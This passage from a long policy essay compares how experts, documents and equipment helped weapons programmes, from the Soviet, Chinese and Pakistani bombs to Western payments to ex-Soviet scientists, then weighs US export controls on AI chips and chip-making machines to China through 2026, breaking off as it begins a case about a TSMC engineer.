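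Soviet missiles and instructors probably saved China several years on its first missile, while Qian probably did more for the later ones by securing money, people and a sensible plan. The evidence for this has weaknesses. Kulacki and Lewis (2009), in *A Place for One's Mat*, warn that political authorities vet Chinese histories of the space programme, and that some accounts of the same event are almost identical. Chinese writers had reason to praise a national hero and play down Soviet help, which Soviet officials had reason to exaggerate. Soviet officials claimed to have saved the Chinese nuclear programme at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects that figure and treats the aid as a long-term hindrance. Shen and Xia, who used archives from both countries, conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without Soviet aid. Their view fits the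 record better because Soviet engineers had designed so much of China's nuclear industry.

### Paying Soviet scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union broke up, its weapons experts lost much of their income. State funding for science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994. Vladimir Nechai, director of Chelyabinsk-70, one of the two main Soviet bomb-design laboratories, killed himself in October 1996. His staff had gone unpaid for five months (Weiner, 2011, *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*).

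Western governments feared that former Soviet weapons experts would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. The United States and its partners set up Science Centers in Moscow and Kyiv, which paid weapons scientists for civilian research. In 1994 the US Department of Energy added the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paired institutes with American companies in the hope of creating lasting jobs. It paid participants directly into their personal bank accounts. In 1998 the department added a separate programme for Russia's closed nuclear cities.

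By the Department of Energy's count, the 1994 programme had paid 16,770 people and created 2,790 private-sector jobs by April 2007. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), doubted both numbers. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) covers 97 projects with about 6,450 participants, more than half of whom had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. The participants included 972 people born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. One institute credited with 350 new jobs told the auditors that it had employed 160 people, mostly part-time. The department had relied on companies and institutes to report jobs in good faith.

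Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, so a programme meant to reduce the danger from old weapons laboratories was helping to staff them. Some of the institutes it paid also supplied technology and expertise for the reactor that Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran, according to Arnaudo's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*. A senior Russian atomic official told the auditors that the programme was no longer relevant. The Energy Department disagreed that the programme needed reassessment and had already extended it to scientists in Iraq and Libya.

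Counting payments could not show whether anyone had changed their mind about working abroad. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, therefore surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes, half of whom had received Western grants. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The share was 12 per cent among those with Western grants and 25 per cent among the rest, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball.

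Ball concluded that "the programs work", but the gap may have another cause. The grants were not awarded at random, and scientists who won them probably had more contacts and better prospects in the West, so they may have been less interested in Iran to begin with. Rejected applicants would make a fairer comparison, but there were only about 70 of them, and Ball's figure combines them with people who had never applied. Ball and Gerber's conference paper of the same year adds that Russian grants did not reduce willingness to go. That counts against the idea that money alone kept people at home, and fits the possibility that Western contacts mattered more.

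The survey also missed the people who worried governments most, because Russia's atomic ministry refused access to its institutes, which included the bomb laboratories. It is somewhat reassuring that scientists in the sample who had done weapons-related work were no more or less willing to go than the others. The survey also measured whether scientists would consider a job, not whether they took one. The State Department paid for the study through the same Science Centers programme it was evaluating, and Ball worked at Livermore, one of the laboratories that ran American projects in Russia. But the findings were not simply good news for the sponsors, since the paper warned that a fifth was a dangerous number.

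### The transfers that are known

The best-known case is that of Vyacheslav Danilenko, who worked in Iran from 1996 to 2002. In November 2011 the IAEA reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop explosive technology usable in a nuclear weapon. Albright, Brannan and colleagues identified the expert as Danilenko in *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program?*. Danilenko denied helping with any nuclear programme.

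Danilenko was a leading specialist in nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that form in explosions and have industrial uses. Porter (2011), in *IAEA's "Soviet Nuclear Scientist" Never Worked on Weapons*, wrote that he had worked only on these. Gorwitz, in *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, replied that he had spent almost thirty years at the Chelyabinsk-70 laboratory and had published work on explosions and measuring methods vital to Soviet weapons. Danilenko himself told The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) that he had worked at the laboratory but not on weapons. Gorwitz has the better evidence on Danilenko's background, but it does not settle what he taught in Iran. Making nanodiamonds and working on weapons require much of the same knowledge, so his expertise was dual-use, as a machine tool can be. A government would find it harder to put a man who makes industrial diamonds on a control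 list than a machine tool.

North Korea recruited more openly. Its representatives approached Anatoly Rubtsov, a Russian physicist, at a seminar in Beijing in April 1991, and its Moscow embassy paid him to find others, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*. In February 1992 Rubtsov began looking for missile specialists in Miass, a town in the Urals, and offered them $1,500 to $4,000 a month. In October 1992 Russian security officials at a Moscow airport stopped more than 60 specialists from the Makeyev missile centre who were leaving for North Korea, the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korean Missiles Have Russian Roots, Explosive Theory Suggests* reported in 2000. IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles* puts the arrests in the summer of 1993 and includes family members in the count.

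Experts disagree about whether other engineers reached North Korea. Some thought Russian help had stopped in the early 1990s, and others believed it had continued. Some later North Korean missiles resemble Makeyev designs, but the evidence that North Korea obtained those designs is partly circumstantial, and it could have acquired the drawings without the engineers who made them.

Less is known about biological weapons experts. About 300 former staff of Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons organisation, had emigrated, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Igor Domaradskij, a former laboratory director, wrote that in March 1992 he was so desperate for work that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

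### Why there was no exodus

Carrigan observed in 2007 that the mass flight of Soviet scientists to hostile states had never happened, although many had moved to the West and Libya, North Korea and Pakistan were all building nuclear programmes at the time. She explains this by her finding that successful states relied on their own students returning from training abroad, often under a civilian energy programme, and so rarely hired foreigners. Britain, France and China did this in the 1950s, and India, Pakistan, Iraq and Iran later. The Soviet advisers in China are only a partial exception, since an allied government sent them and their main job was to teach.

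Danilenko's work became public after Carrigan wrote, and it is stronger evidence against her rule because Iran hired him, a foreign specialist, for a skill it lacked. But he was one man in a programme of thousands of Iranians, so her broader point still holds.

The rival explanation for the absence of an exodus is that the programmes worked. Bellona (2008), a Norwegian environmental group, judged that they apparently had, because so little nuclear know-how in hostile countries could be traced to Russia. But the same would be true if scientists had stayed for other reasons. Pay also collapsed from 1992, before the main programmes were running, and half of the scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey never received a Western grant. If grants had been preventing an exodus, many of the people without them should have left.

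Other things kept the Soviet experts at home or drew them elsewhere. Tens of thousands left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen in Russian cities, according to Schweitzer's *Swords into Market Shares* (2000), and thousands more emigrated. The missile engineers whom Russian police stopped at the airport on their way to North Korea show that some demand existed and that high pay could attract a large group.

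The threat of a mass exodus was therefore probably overstated, and the programmes probably made a modest difference to a minority. They may still have been worth their cost, because one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do serious damage, as the National Academies warned in a review of the Moscow centre. But paying thousands of people, many with no weapons experience, is an inefficient way to reach one or two.

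Western governments also gave less attention to foreigners who came to Russia to study. Parrish and Robinson (2000) reported that the brain drain increasingly took this form, and that in July 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. Carrigan notes that as late as 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. The payments to Russian scientists did not restrict that training, and the students took home what they learned.

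## What the weapons cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. For a programme that never produced a weapon, the limiting input is whatever it still lacked at the end. Most of the time figures are rough, and several rest on one person's memory or a single intelligence estimate.

| Case | People | Documents | Equipment and materials | Limiting input | Outcome | Time saved or lost |
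|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb, 1942–1949 | About 200 Germans | Tested American design, reports on production | German uranium stock | Uranium, then pure metal, then plutonium | Test in 1949 | Spies saved one to two years |
| British bomb, 1947–1952 | More than 20 Los Alamos veterans | Manual written from memory | Little | Plutonium | Test in 1952 | No estimate |
| Soviet missiles, 1945–1949 | German specialists, useful mainly until 1948 | Partial sets | Ten V-2s, parts, test stands | Factories and materials | Soviet-made copy flown in 1948 | Perhaps some years saved by all three together |
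| American missiles, from 1945 | Von Braun's team | 14 tons | Parts for about 100 V-2s | Money, until the mid-1950s | Redstone flown in 1953 | No estimate |
| Chinese missiles, 1956–1964 | Qian Xuesen, about 100 Soviet specialists | Blueprints | Sample R-2 missiles | Skill in designing a whole missile | Copy flown in 1960, own design in 1964 | Several years saved on the first missile |
| Chinese bomb, 1957–1964 | At least 640 Soviet specialists, returning scientists | Some blueprints | Reactor, cyclotron, plant equipment | Probably fissile material | Test in 1964 | Soviet withdrawal cost less than about three years |
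| Egyptian missiles, 1960s | German and Austrian engineers | Little known | European parts | Guidance system | Rockets flew but were never usable weapons | No gain |
| Pakistani bomb, from 1972 | Khan, Chinese technicians | Stolen centrifuge designs, Chinese bomb design | European parts, Chinese enriched uranium | Working centrifuges | Own bomb material by about 1983 | Disputed, from essential help to four years lost |
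| Iraq to 1991 | German engineers, scientists trained abroad | Classified centrifuge drawings, published papers | Machine tools and parts | Enriched uranium | No bomb | Doubtful |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Experts stayed, then dispersed | Hidden blueprints | Inspectors destroyed it | Almost everything except blueprints | No new programme | CIA expected five to seven years to rebuild |
| Libya, 1997–2003 | Some training | Warhead drawings | 220 centrifuges, parts for 10,000 more | Staff able to run a plant | No enrichment | No gain |
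| Iran, from 1987 | Meetings with suppliers, one former Soviet explosives expert | Centrifuge drawings | About 500 older centrifuges | Skill in making and running centrifuges | First working cascade in 2006 | Unclear |
| North Korea, from about 2000 | Visits to Khan's laboratory | Centrifuge designs | About two dozen centrifuges | Unknown | Plant of about 2,000 centrifuges by 2010 | None on the first bomb, unknown on enrichment |

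The table has no row for the former Soviet scientists whom Western governments paid to stay in their home countries, because there is no recipient programme to measure them against.

### Reading the cases in pairs

Libya bought machines but had few people who could run them, while Egypt hired experienced designers but had no firms that could make a guidance system. Neither country got a usable weapon. Together, the two cases count against the idea that a weak country mainly needs the right machines or mainly needs the right people. Both programmes ended under outside pressure, however, so neither shows what another ten years would have brought.

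The Soviet Union and Iraq after 1991 both had documents. Soviet physicists received a tested design on paper, and their government was willing to build an industry to use it. That case rules out the claim that documents are worth little without the people who wrote them. Iraq kept its blueprints and, for a while, most of its experts, yet its programme never came back. This weakens the common warning that people will rebuild whatever inspectors destroy, but does not refute it, because Iraq does not seem to have tried. Iran did rebuild after the Stuxnet attack, but its workshops were intact and its engineers had never stopped working.

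In all four cases, foreign help saved time only where the recipient could supply most of the rest itself. That ability, or the lack of it, was visible beforehand, in pre-war Soviet physics and in Libya's lack of industry, so the claim does not depend on inferring a country's ability from its later success. All four programmes also needed lasting government support, but this is less useful for prediction because outsiders often learn how determined a government was only from what it achieved.

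The rule about ability applies much more to machines than to fissile material, because a recipient needs far less industry to use fissile material than to run a centrifuge plant. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Parsing the Hype* (2010), China gave Pakistan a bomb design, help with enrichment, and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Iraq's crash programme of 1990 also relied on ready-made fissile material.

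### Does foreign help speed up a programme?

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) estimated how "sensitive" assistance from other governments affected the spread of nuclear weapons across 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. Sensitive assistance meant help with designing or building a weapon, a significant amount of bomb-grade material, or help with building a plant to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Twelve countries had received some. He used a hazard model, which estimates the yearly chance that a country without the bomb gets it. Assistance multiplied that chance by about eight across all countries, and by a little over four among the 18 with an active weapons programme.

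The lower figure is the better guide to whether help speeds up a programme, because all 18 countries were trying to build a bomb. But it is very uncertain, as Kroenig's standard error implies a 95 per cent range from about 1.1 to 17 times. Only nine countries acquired the bomb in his period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received assistance by his definition. The result held when he left out any one of the three, but each of those tests still relied on the other two.

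A country's own industry mattered more in the same model. Countries that made steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity were about thirty times as likely to acquire the bomb in a given year as countries below that level. This agrees with the case histories, in which recipients' ability to absorb foreign help explains much of what they got from it.

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), argues that outside help can slow a recipient down. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages: a country gets access to it, puts it to use, fits it into its existing programme, and then other governments react. Trouble at a later stage can cancel what the country gained earlier. He tests this on the Khan network, where he thinks help ought to have worked unusually well.

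Montgomery builds on Kemp's view that Khan's stolen designs may have slowed Pakistan down. He adds that Pakistan dropped a plan for a simpler centrifuge so that it could use Khan's designs, and then had to change its other enrichment plans. Kemp estimated that Pakistan worked on its eventual design for six years, compared with an average of about two for independent programmes. Khan's customers used the same parts, so their orders also helped foreign intelligence agencies track them. Montgomery counts the episode as a success for nonproliferation.

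Kemp's figures imply a loss of four years, which is probably too high given Pakistan's weak industry. North Korea also fits Montgomery's argument poorly, since it chose the better of Pakistan's two main centrifuge models and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. He points out that its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's goods did not bring that date forward, but he accepts that they have probably enlarged its arsenal since.

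Kroenig and Montgomery disagree most directly about secrecy. Kroenig argues that foreign help shortens the time in which other governments can apply pressure, while Montgomery argues that it exposes a programme. Each seems to be right about a different kind of supplier. France built Israel's reactor and plutonium plant, and by the time American intelligence understood how far the work had gone, the United States had few options left. Khan's dealers ordered from many private firms, which intelligence agencies could watch.

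Governments also sent much more instruction with their equipment than Khan did. By Kroenig's account, France trained Israeli scientists and let Israelis observe its nuclear tests, and Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was fully working. This instruction may explain why all three of Kroenig's successful recipients had help from a government. But France also helped Japan and Taiwan, Germany helped Brazil, and none of these countries built a bomb. Their reasons were largely political, so their cases are weak evidence of how useful the help was.

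### Civilian help and power stations

Civilian nuclear help is much more common than sensitive help, so researchers have more cases to study. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements that governments signed between 1950 and 2000. Using statistical tests and case studies, he found that countries that received this help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they also faced a security threat. He thinks that even training scientists raises the risk. Fuhrmann's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* gives examples of both channels. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, while North Korean scientists trained in the Soviet Union and South African scientists trained in the United States.

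The chief weakness of this work is that it counts agreements, which do not always lead to transfers. Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), notes that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. A government already considering a bomb also has reason to sign more agreements. Kroenig replied to Fuhrmann in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues' *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). At the Carnegie Endowment that year, he argued that help with an ordinary power reactor was much less dangerous than help with weapon designs, bomb material or the plants that make it.

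Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) examined technical aid from the IAEA. According to Miller, it found that countries that received aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel) were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. Here too, the recipients chose what to ask for, and a government interested in weapons would ask for this kind of aid.

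*Curbing Nuclear Latency* (Kim 2018) argues that the link between civilian help and weapons holds only for the first half of the nuclear era. It credits the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agreed on common restrictions from the mid-1970s. If that is right, limits on what suppliers sold broke the link even though students kept training abroad, which would be good evidence for equipment controls. But many countries also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in these years, so the timing alone cannot show which change mattered.

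Miller asked a narrower question, whether nuclear power stations lead to weapons, and compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000. Countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, against 0.20 per cent for the rest. These percentages rest on about four and eleven starts respectively. When he counted only working reactors, countries with them were slightly less likely to start a programme than those without. After he allowed for income and industry, the odds were 1.4 times as high with a reactor running or under construction, but he could not distinguish that effect from zero.

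He also looked at the 17 countries that tried to build a bomb after 1954. Four of the nine with a nuclear energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one. The study's main weakness is its small sample. If he had counted North Korea as having an energy programme, the figures would have been five of ten and two of seven, which looks like a real advantage for countries with such programmes.

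Miller's explanation is that a nuclear energy programme gives a country trained staff and reactors but also makes the country easier to watch and punish. Inspectors visit the sites, intelligence agencies track its purchases, and most power reactors depend on foreign fuel that sanctions could cut off. His result and Fuhrmann's can both be true, because the agreements Fuhrmann studied cover training and research reactors as well as power stations. The two results are roughly what we would expect if training were the dangerous part of civilian help, but neither study compared training with hardware directly.

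### Studies of the experts themselves

Hymans reports in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that at least half of the weapons projects governments launched after 1970 definitively failed, and that most of the others took far longer than expected, even though nuclear knowledge and equipment had spread widely. He blames rulers in developing countries who undermine the professional spirit of their scientists, and supports this with detailed histories of the programmes in Iraq, China, Yugoslavia and Argentina.

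Hymans's argument about mismanagement fits parts of the Iraqi record, such as the quarrel that split the enrichment programme and left Saddam's son-in-law in charge of half of it. But war and inspections ended that programme, so its failure cannot be clearly attributed to mismanagement. The Soviet bomb is harder to reconcile with the argument, since its designers succeeded while working in fear of punishment. Hymans's claim, however, concerns developing countries, and the Soviet Union had many more scientists, so mistreating them may have done less damage.

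Baxter (2021), in *Nuclear Communities*, used statistical models to study how a country's nuclear specialists were connected. He found that the size and cohesion of these communities, how far secrecy divided them, and how much they relied on institutions to stay in touch helped to explain whether a country got the bomb and how long it took. Too much reliance on institutions was especially important. How experts are organised is therefore a separate factor from how many there are. But causation may also run the other way, since a programme that is going well will attract specialists and bring them into contact. Baxter (2026), in *Tacit Knowledge Networks and Nuclear Energy Aspirants*, turned to case studies of countries in Southeast Asia and the Middle East that want nuclear power.

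### Why the numbers settle so little

Only ten countries have built a nuclear weapon. Miller, citing a 2016 review by Mark Bell, counts more than thirty factors that researchers have identified as significant predictors of proliferation. With so few successes, reclassifying one country can change a result. For example, Iran's reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began, and when Miller left Iran out, the one marginally significant effect in his main models disappeared.

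Recipients also differ from other countries before any help arrives. Suppose twenty countries want a bomb, ten with strong industry and ten with weak industry. Half of the strong ones succeed, none of the weak ones do, and foreign help makes no difference. If suppliers help eight strong countries and two weak ones, four of the ten recipients will succeed, against one of the ten others, and help will seem to have quadrupled the chance of success. If suppliers instead help eight weak countries and two strong ones, the figures reverse and help will seem harmful.

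Nuclear assistance has gone both to countries with strong industry and to countries that doubted their own. In Kroenig's yearly data, countries above his industrial threshold account for 75 per cent of the observations with assistance and 23 per cent of those without. Khan's customers were mostly countries that lacked confidence in their own industry. In 1989, according to the Carnegie Endowment, one of his associates offered centrifuge designs to South Africa, which thought the price too high. South Africa had already built bombs using its own enrichment method and could do without the designs.

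Kroenig tried to correct for this by matching each assisted observation with an unassisted one that was similar in income, industry, rivalries, alliances and politics. The estimated effect grew to more than thirteen times, which is a serious answer to the objection that he was only measuring industry. But matching can account only for measured factors, and his did not include the number of trained nuclear scientists or how badly the government wanted a bomb. The estimate also still depended on only three assisted countries that succeeded.

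Secrecy distorts the record. Kroenig counted a transfer only if two sources confirmed it, so his data omit well-hidden transfers. Programmes that bought abroad are also easier to find than unaided ones, because suppliers keep records and talk. A small unaided effort that failed in a few years may have left no trace. The known failures therefore probably overrepresent countries with foreign suppliers, which makes help look less useful than it was and working alone look quicker. This bias could affect Montgomery's comparison of six years with two.

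Expectations about equipment have also misled intelligence agencies. According to Miller, the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq in 1983 and judged that the country's chances of getting a bomb by the 1990s depended critically on buying a foreign reactor. Iraq was already working on enrichment with machines it could largely build itself.

Experts and machines usually arrive together, and none of these studies fully separates them. Hymans and Baxter study people without weighing them against hardware. Miller's power programmes include both trained staff and reactors. Fuhrmann comes closest by treating training as a risk in its own right, but he does not rank it against reactors. Kroenig's data can't separate them either, because all twelve recipients had help with a plant and none received only a weapon design. His definition of assistance also leaves out theft and the return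 of a country's own scientists, so he counts the Soviet Union, which had Fuchs's papers, and Britain, which had its Los Alamos veterans, as getting the bomb without assistance.

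## Controls on AI chips and on the machines that make them

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from getting advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. China has far more engineers and industry than Libya or Pakistan had when they began buying centrifuge equipment, so few doubt that it could use the chips. The success of the controls therefore depends on how long China needs to replace the hardware it can no longer buy.

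### The argument for controlling compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for governing AI through its hardware. The paper, by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, starts from the inputs to AI development, which are data, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns from data), compute and skilled people. Data, algorithms and finished models are digital, so anyone who obtains a copy can make more, whereas a chip can be in only one place at a time. The paper concludes that compute is the easiest of these inputs for a government to withhold.

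Withholding hardware achieves something only if compute matters. Sastry and colleagues point out that the general performance of large language models improves predictably as developers use more compute, and that modern AI took off around 2012, when researchers began training models on graphics chips. They acknowledge a bias towards finding compute important, because they study deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, which uses a lot of compute. They also note that the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, came from researchers who used about as much compute as others already had. More chips would not have produced that design, though compute may be the limiting input for a laboratory that knows what to do with it.

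Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one large data centre that draws a great deal of power. Such a site is far easier to find than a centrifuge plant, but individual chips are small and valuable, so a shipment of them is no easier to find than other contraband. Governments can set numerical limits on chips because it is easy to measure how much calculation a set of them can do, whereas there is no comparable unit for know-how.

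The United States gets most of its leverage from the concentration of the industry. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the design of AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuits on silicon. If several countries sold equally good chips and machines, a buyer refused by one could go to another. A country that loses its supply has a strong reason to develop other sources, which could make the industry less concentrated.

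Sastry and colleagues list this among the limits of their approach, along with smuggling, better algorithms that need less compute, and small specialised models that could be dangerous without much compute. They also discuss measures meant to do more than slow a rival, such as an international register of chips, compulsory reporting of large training runs, and chips that a regulator could restrict remotely, but they disagree widely among themselves about which of these would be desirable.

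### Chips and enriched uranium

Many people who favour such controls compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material. One proposal, "Chips for Peace", borrows from President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Member countries would regulate their own AI, share the benefits and together withhold the main inputs to AI from countries that stayed out.

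The review also covers a study by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. As Hatz summarises his argument, an AI project with security as good as that at Los Alamos would still leak its key ideas, and rival teams would stay close behind. If so, a government cannot rely on keeping AI methods secret, and chips are one of the few things left to control.

Critics of the nuclear comparison say that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it is worth learning when a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not support any particular control on chips.

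*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, raises the objection most relevant to chips, that no input to AI can be kept from others the way plutonium and enriched uranium can. It says that Chinese companies can learn to make advanced chips in time, that slightly older expertise is already spreading, and that better algorithms reduce the need for the best hardware. It also argues that AI becomes useful gradually, whereas even one crude bomb transforms a country's position. It accepts that export controls give the country that imposes them more time, and asks what that country will do with it.

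The commentary is less convincing when it attributes nuclear control to scarce, geographically concentrated raw materials. The Soviet Union found plenty of uranium once it searched hard enough. The main constraint was the ability to turn ore into bomb material, which countries gradually acquired. In this comparison, chip-making machines correspond to centrifuges, and Kemp's finding that most countries could develop a simple centrifuge themselves supports the critics. But an EUV machine is far more complicated than Zippe's centrifuge, so Kemp's average of two years does not indicate how long China will need.

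Chips also differ from fissile material in how much a country needs. A bomb takes a certain amount of uranium or plutonium, but AI companies keep needing more chips, and the chips they own fall behind newer ones within a few years. A control that lets some chips through can therefore still slow a rival, whereas a control that let through enough uranium for a bomb would have failed.

### The American rules in December 2026

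The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It has tightened them since 2022, though not steadily.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, and American help for Chinese plants that make advanced chips |
| November 2023 | Licences for advanced chips going to Chinese companies' units in other countries |
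| December 2024 | Tighter controls on chip-making equipment, and 140 more companies on the list of restricted buyers |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights, which the government never enforced |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for selling some advanced chips to China |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips going to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

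The October 2022 rules included one direct control on people, which required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping Chinese plants make advanced chips. Some who worked for Chinese companies had to leave their jobs. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* traces the later changes to the same aims as the 2022 rules, the first of which was to choke off China's access to the future of AI.

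In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened controls by opening a route for sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 that stay below set limits. One limit is a score of 21,000 for total processing performance, the bureau's measure of how much calculation a chip can do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) noted that Congress was considering limits on remote access to chips that same month, and said the two developments sent mixed signals about what the United States wanted.

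Controls on machines depend on allies, because the United States does not make advanced lithography machines. American policy bars China from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and Dutch rules also restrict some older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Chinese chipmakers still buy many less advanced DUV machines. China accounted for about 16 per cent of the Dutch manufacturer ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026.

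The newest proposed control would cover chips rented over the internet. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can still rent the same chip in a data centre abroad. An earlier bill to close this gap stalled in the Senate. A revised version, the Remote Access Security Act, had passed the House of Representatives by May 2026, when the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that industry and foreign governments were resisting such broad American authority over a cross-border service.

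The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November without waiting for Congress. It controls the chips inside the data centre, which avoids some of the difficulty of treating a rented service as an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones. About 570 chips at the January limit of 21,000 each would reach it.

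Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, to continue. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that they will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters don't need these licences if they report their shipments. The rule formally withdrew the worldwide system of January 2025, including its export category for model weights.

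American controls have extended beyond hardware, however. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American AI company, according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank in Washington.

### What has got through

Chinese companies began working around the controls almost at once. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company, rented Nvidia chips through third parties. SenseTime, which makes image-recognition software, was accused of buying banned parts through intermediaries. Organisations on the American blacklist, including China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, were also gaining access.

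Renting later reached a much larger scale. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by a company that sells data-centre services, says that the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H200, through a data centre in Indonesia. It also says that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, signed contracts worth $1.2 billion to use 15,000 of them through a Japanese provider. A vendor's blog post is a weak source for such numbers, but if they are even roughly right, both deals were far above the new threshold. Each Blackwell chip scores higher than 21,000, so 2,300 of them would total at least four times the threshold.

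Smuggling is harder to measure. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its best guess. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, probably several thousand of them. If the think tank's best guess is close, a case of that size was a small part of the total. Weeks later, the January rule opened a legal route to China for the H200.

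The controls have still hindered China's chipmaking. One Chinese chipmaker told investors that difficulty in getting "bottleneck equipment" had stalled its work, according to CSIS. Three people with knowledge of Chinese chip projects told Reuters in 2025 that the restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and had limited production of advanced chips at Huawei, the electronics company that leads much of the effort. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Kessler had reason to give a low number because he was defending his own policy, and Chinese output has probably grown since. If his figure and the estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 are both near the truth, smugglers brought almost as many chips into China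 that year as Huawei could make in 2025, and the smuggled Nvidia chips were better.

Chinese laboratories have also complained of a shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. DeepSeek was doing well at the time, so he had little need to use the ban as an excuse.

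Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these differences in hardware would suggest. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. Critics can take this as a sign that the controls have failed, while supporters can answer that the gap might not exist without them, and nobody can observe that alternative. Rented and smuggled chips explain part of the closeness, but Chinese laboratories have also learned to do more with less compute, and some have trained models on the answers of American ones. The gap between models is therefore a poor measure of how well the chip controls work. The state of Chinese chipmaking is a better one, because a chip factory, unlike a model's answers, cannot be obtained over the internet.

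### One engineer at three companies

People are also a proliferation channel in the chip industry. Liang Mong-song earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and joined TSMC in 1992, where he became a senior director of research. He left in 2009 after the company passed him over for promotion.

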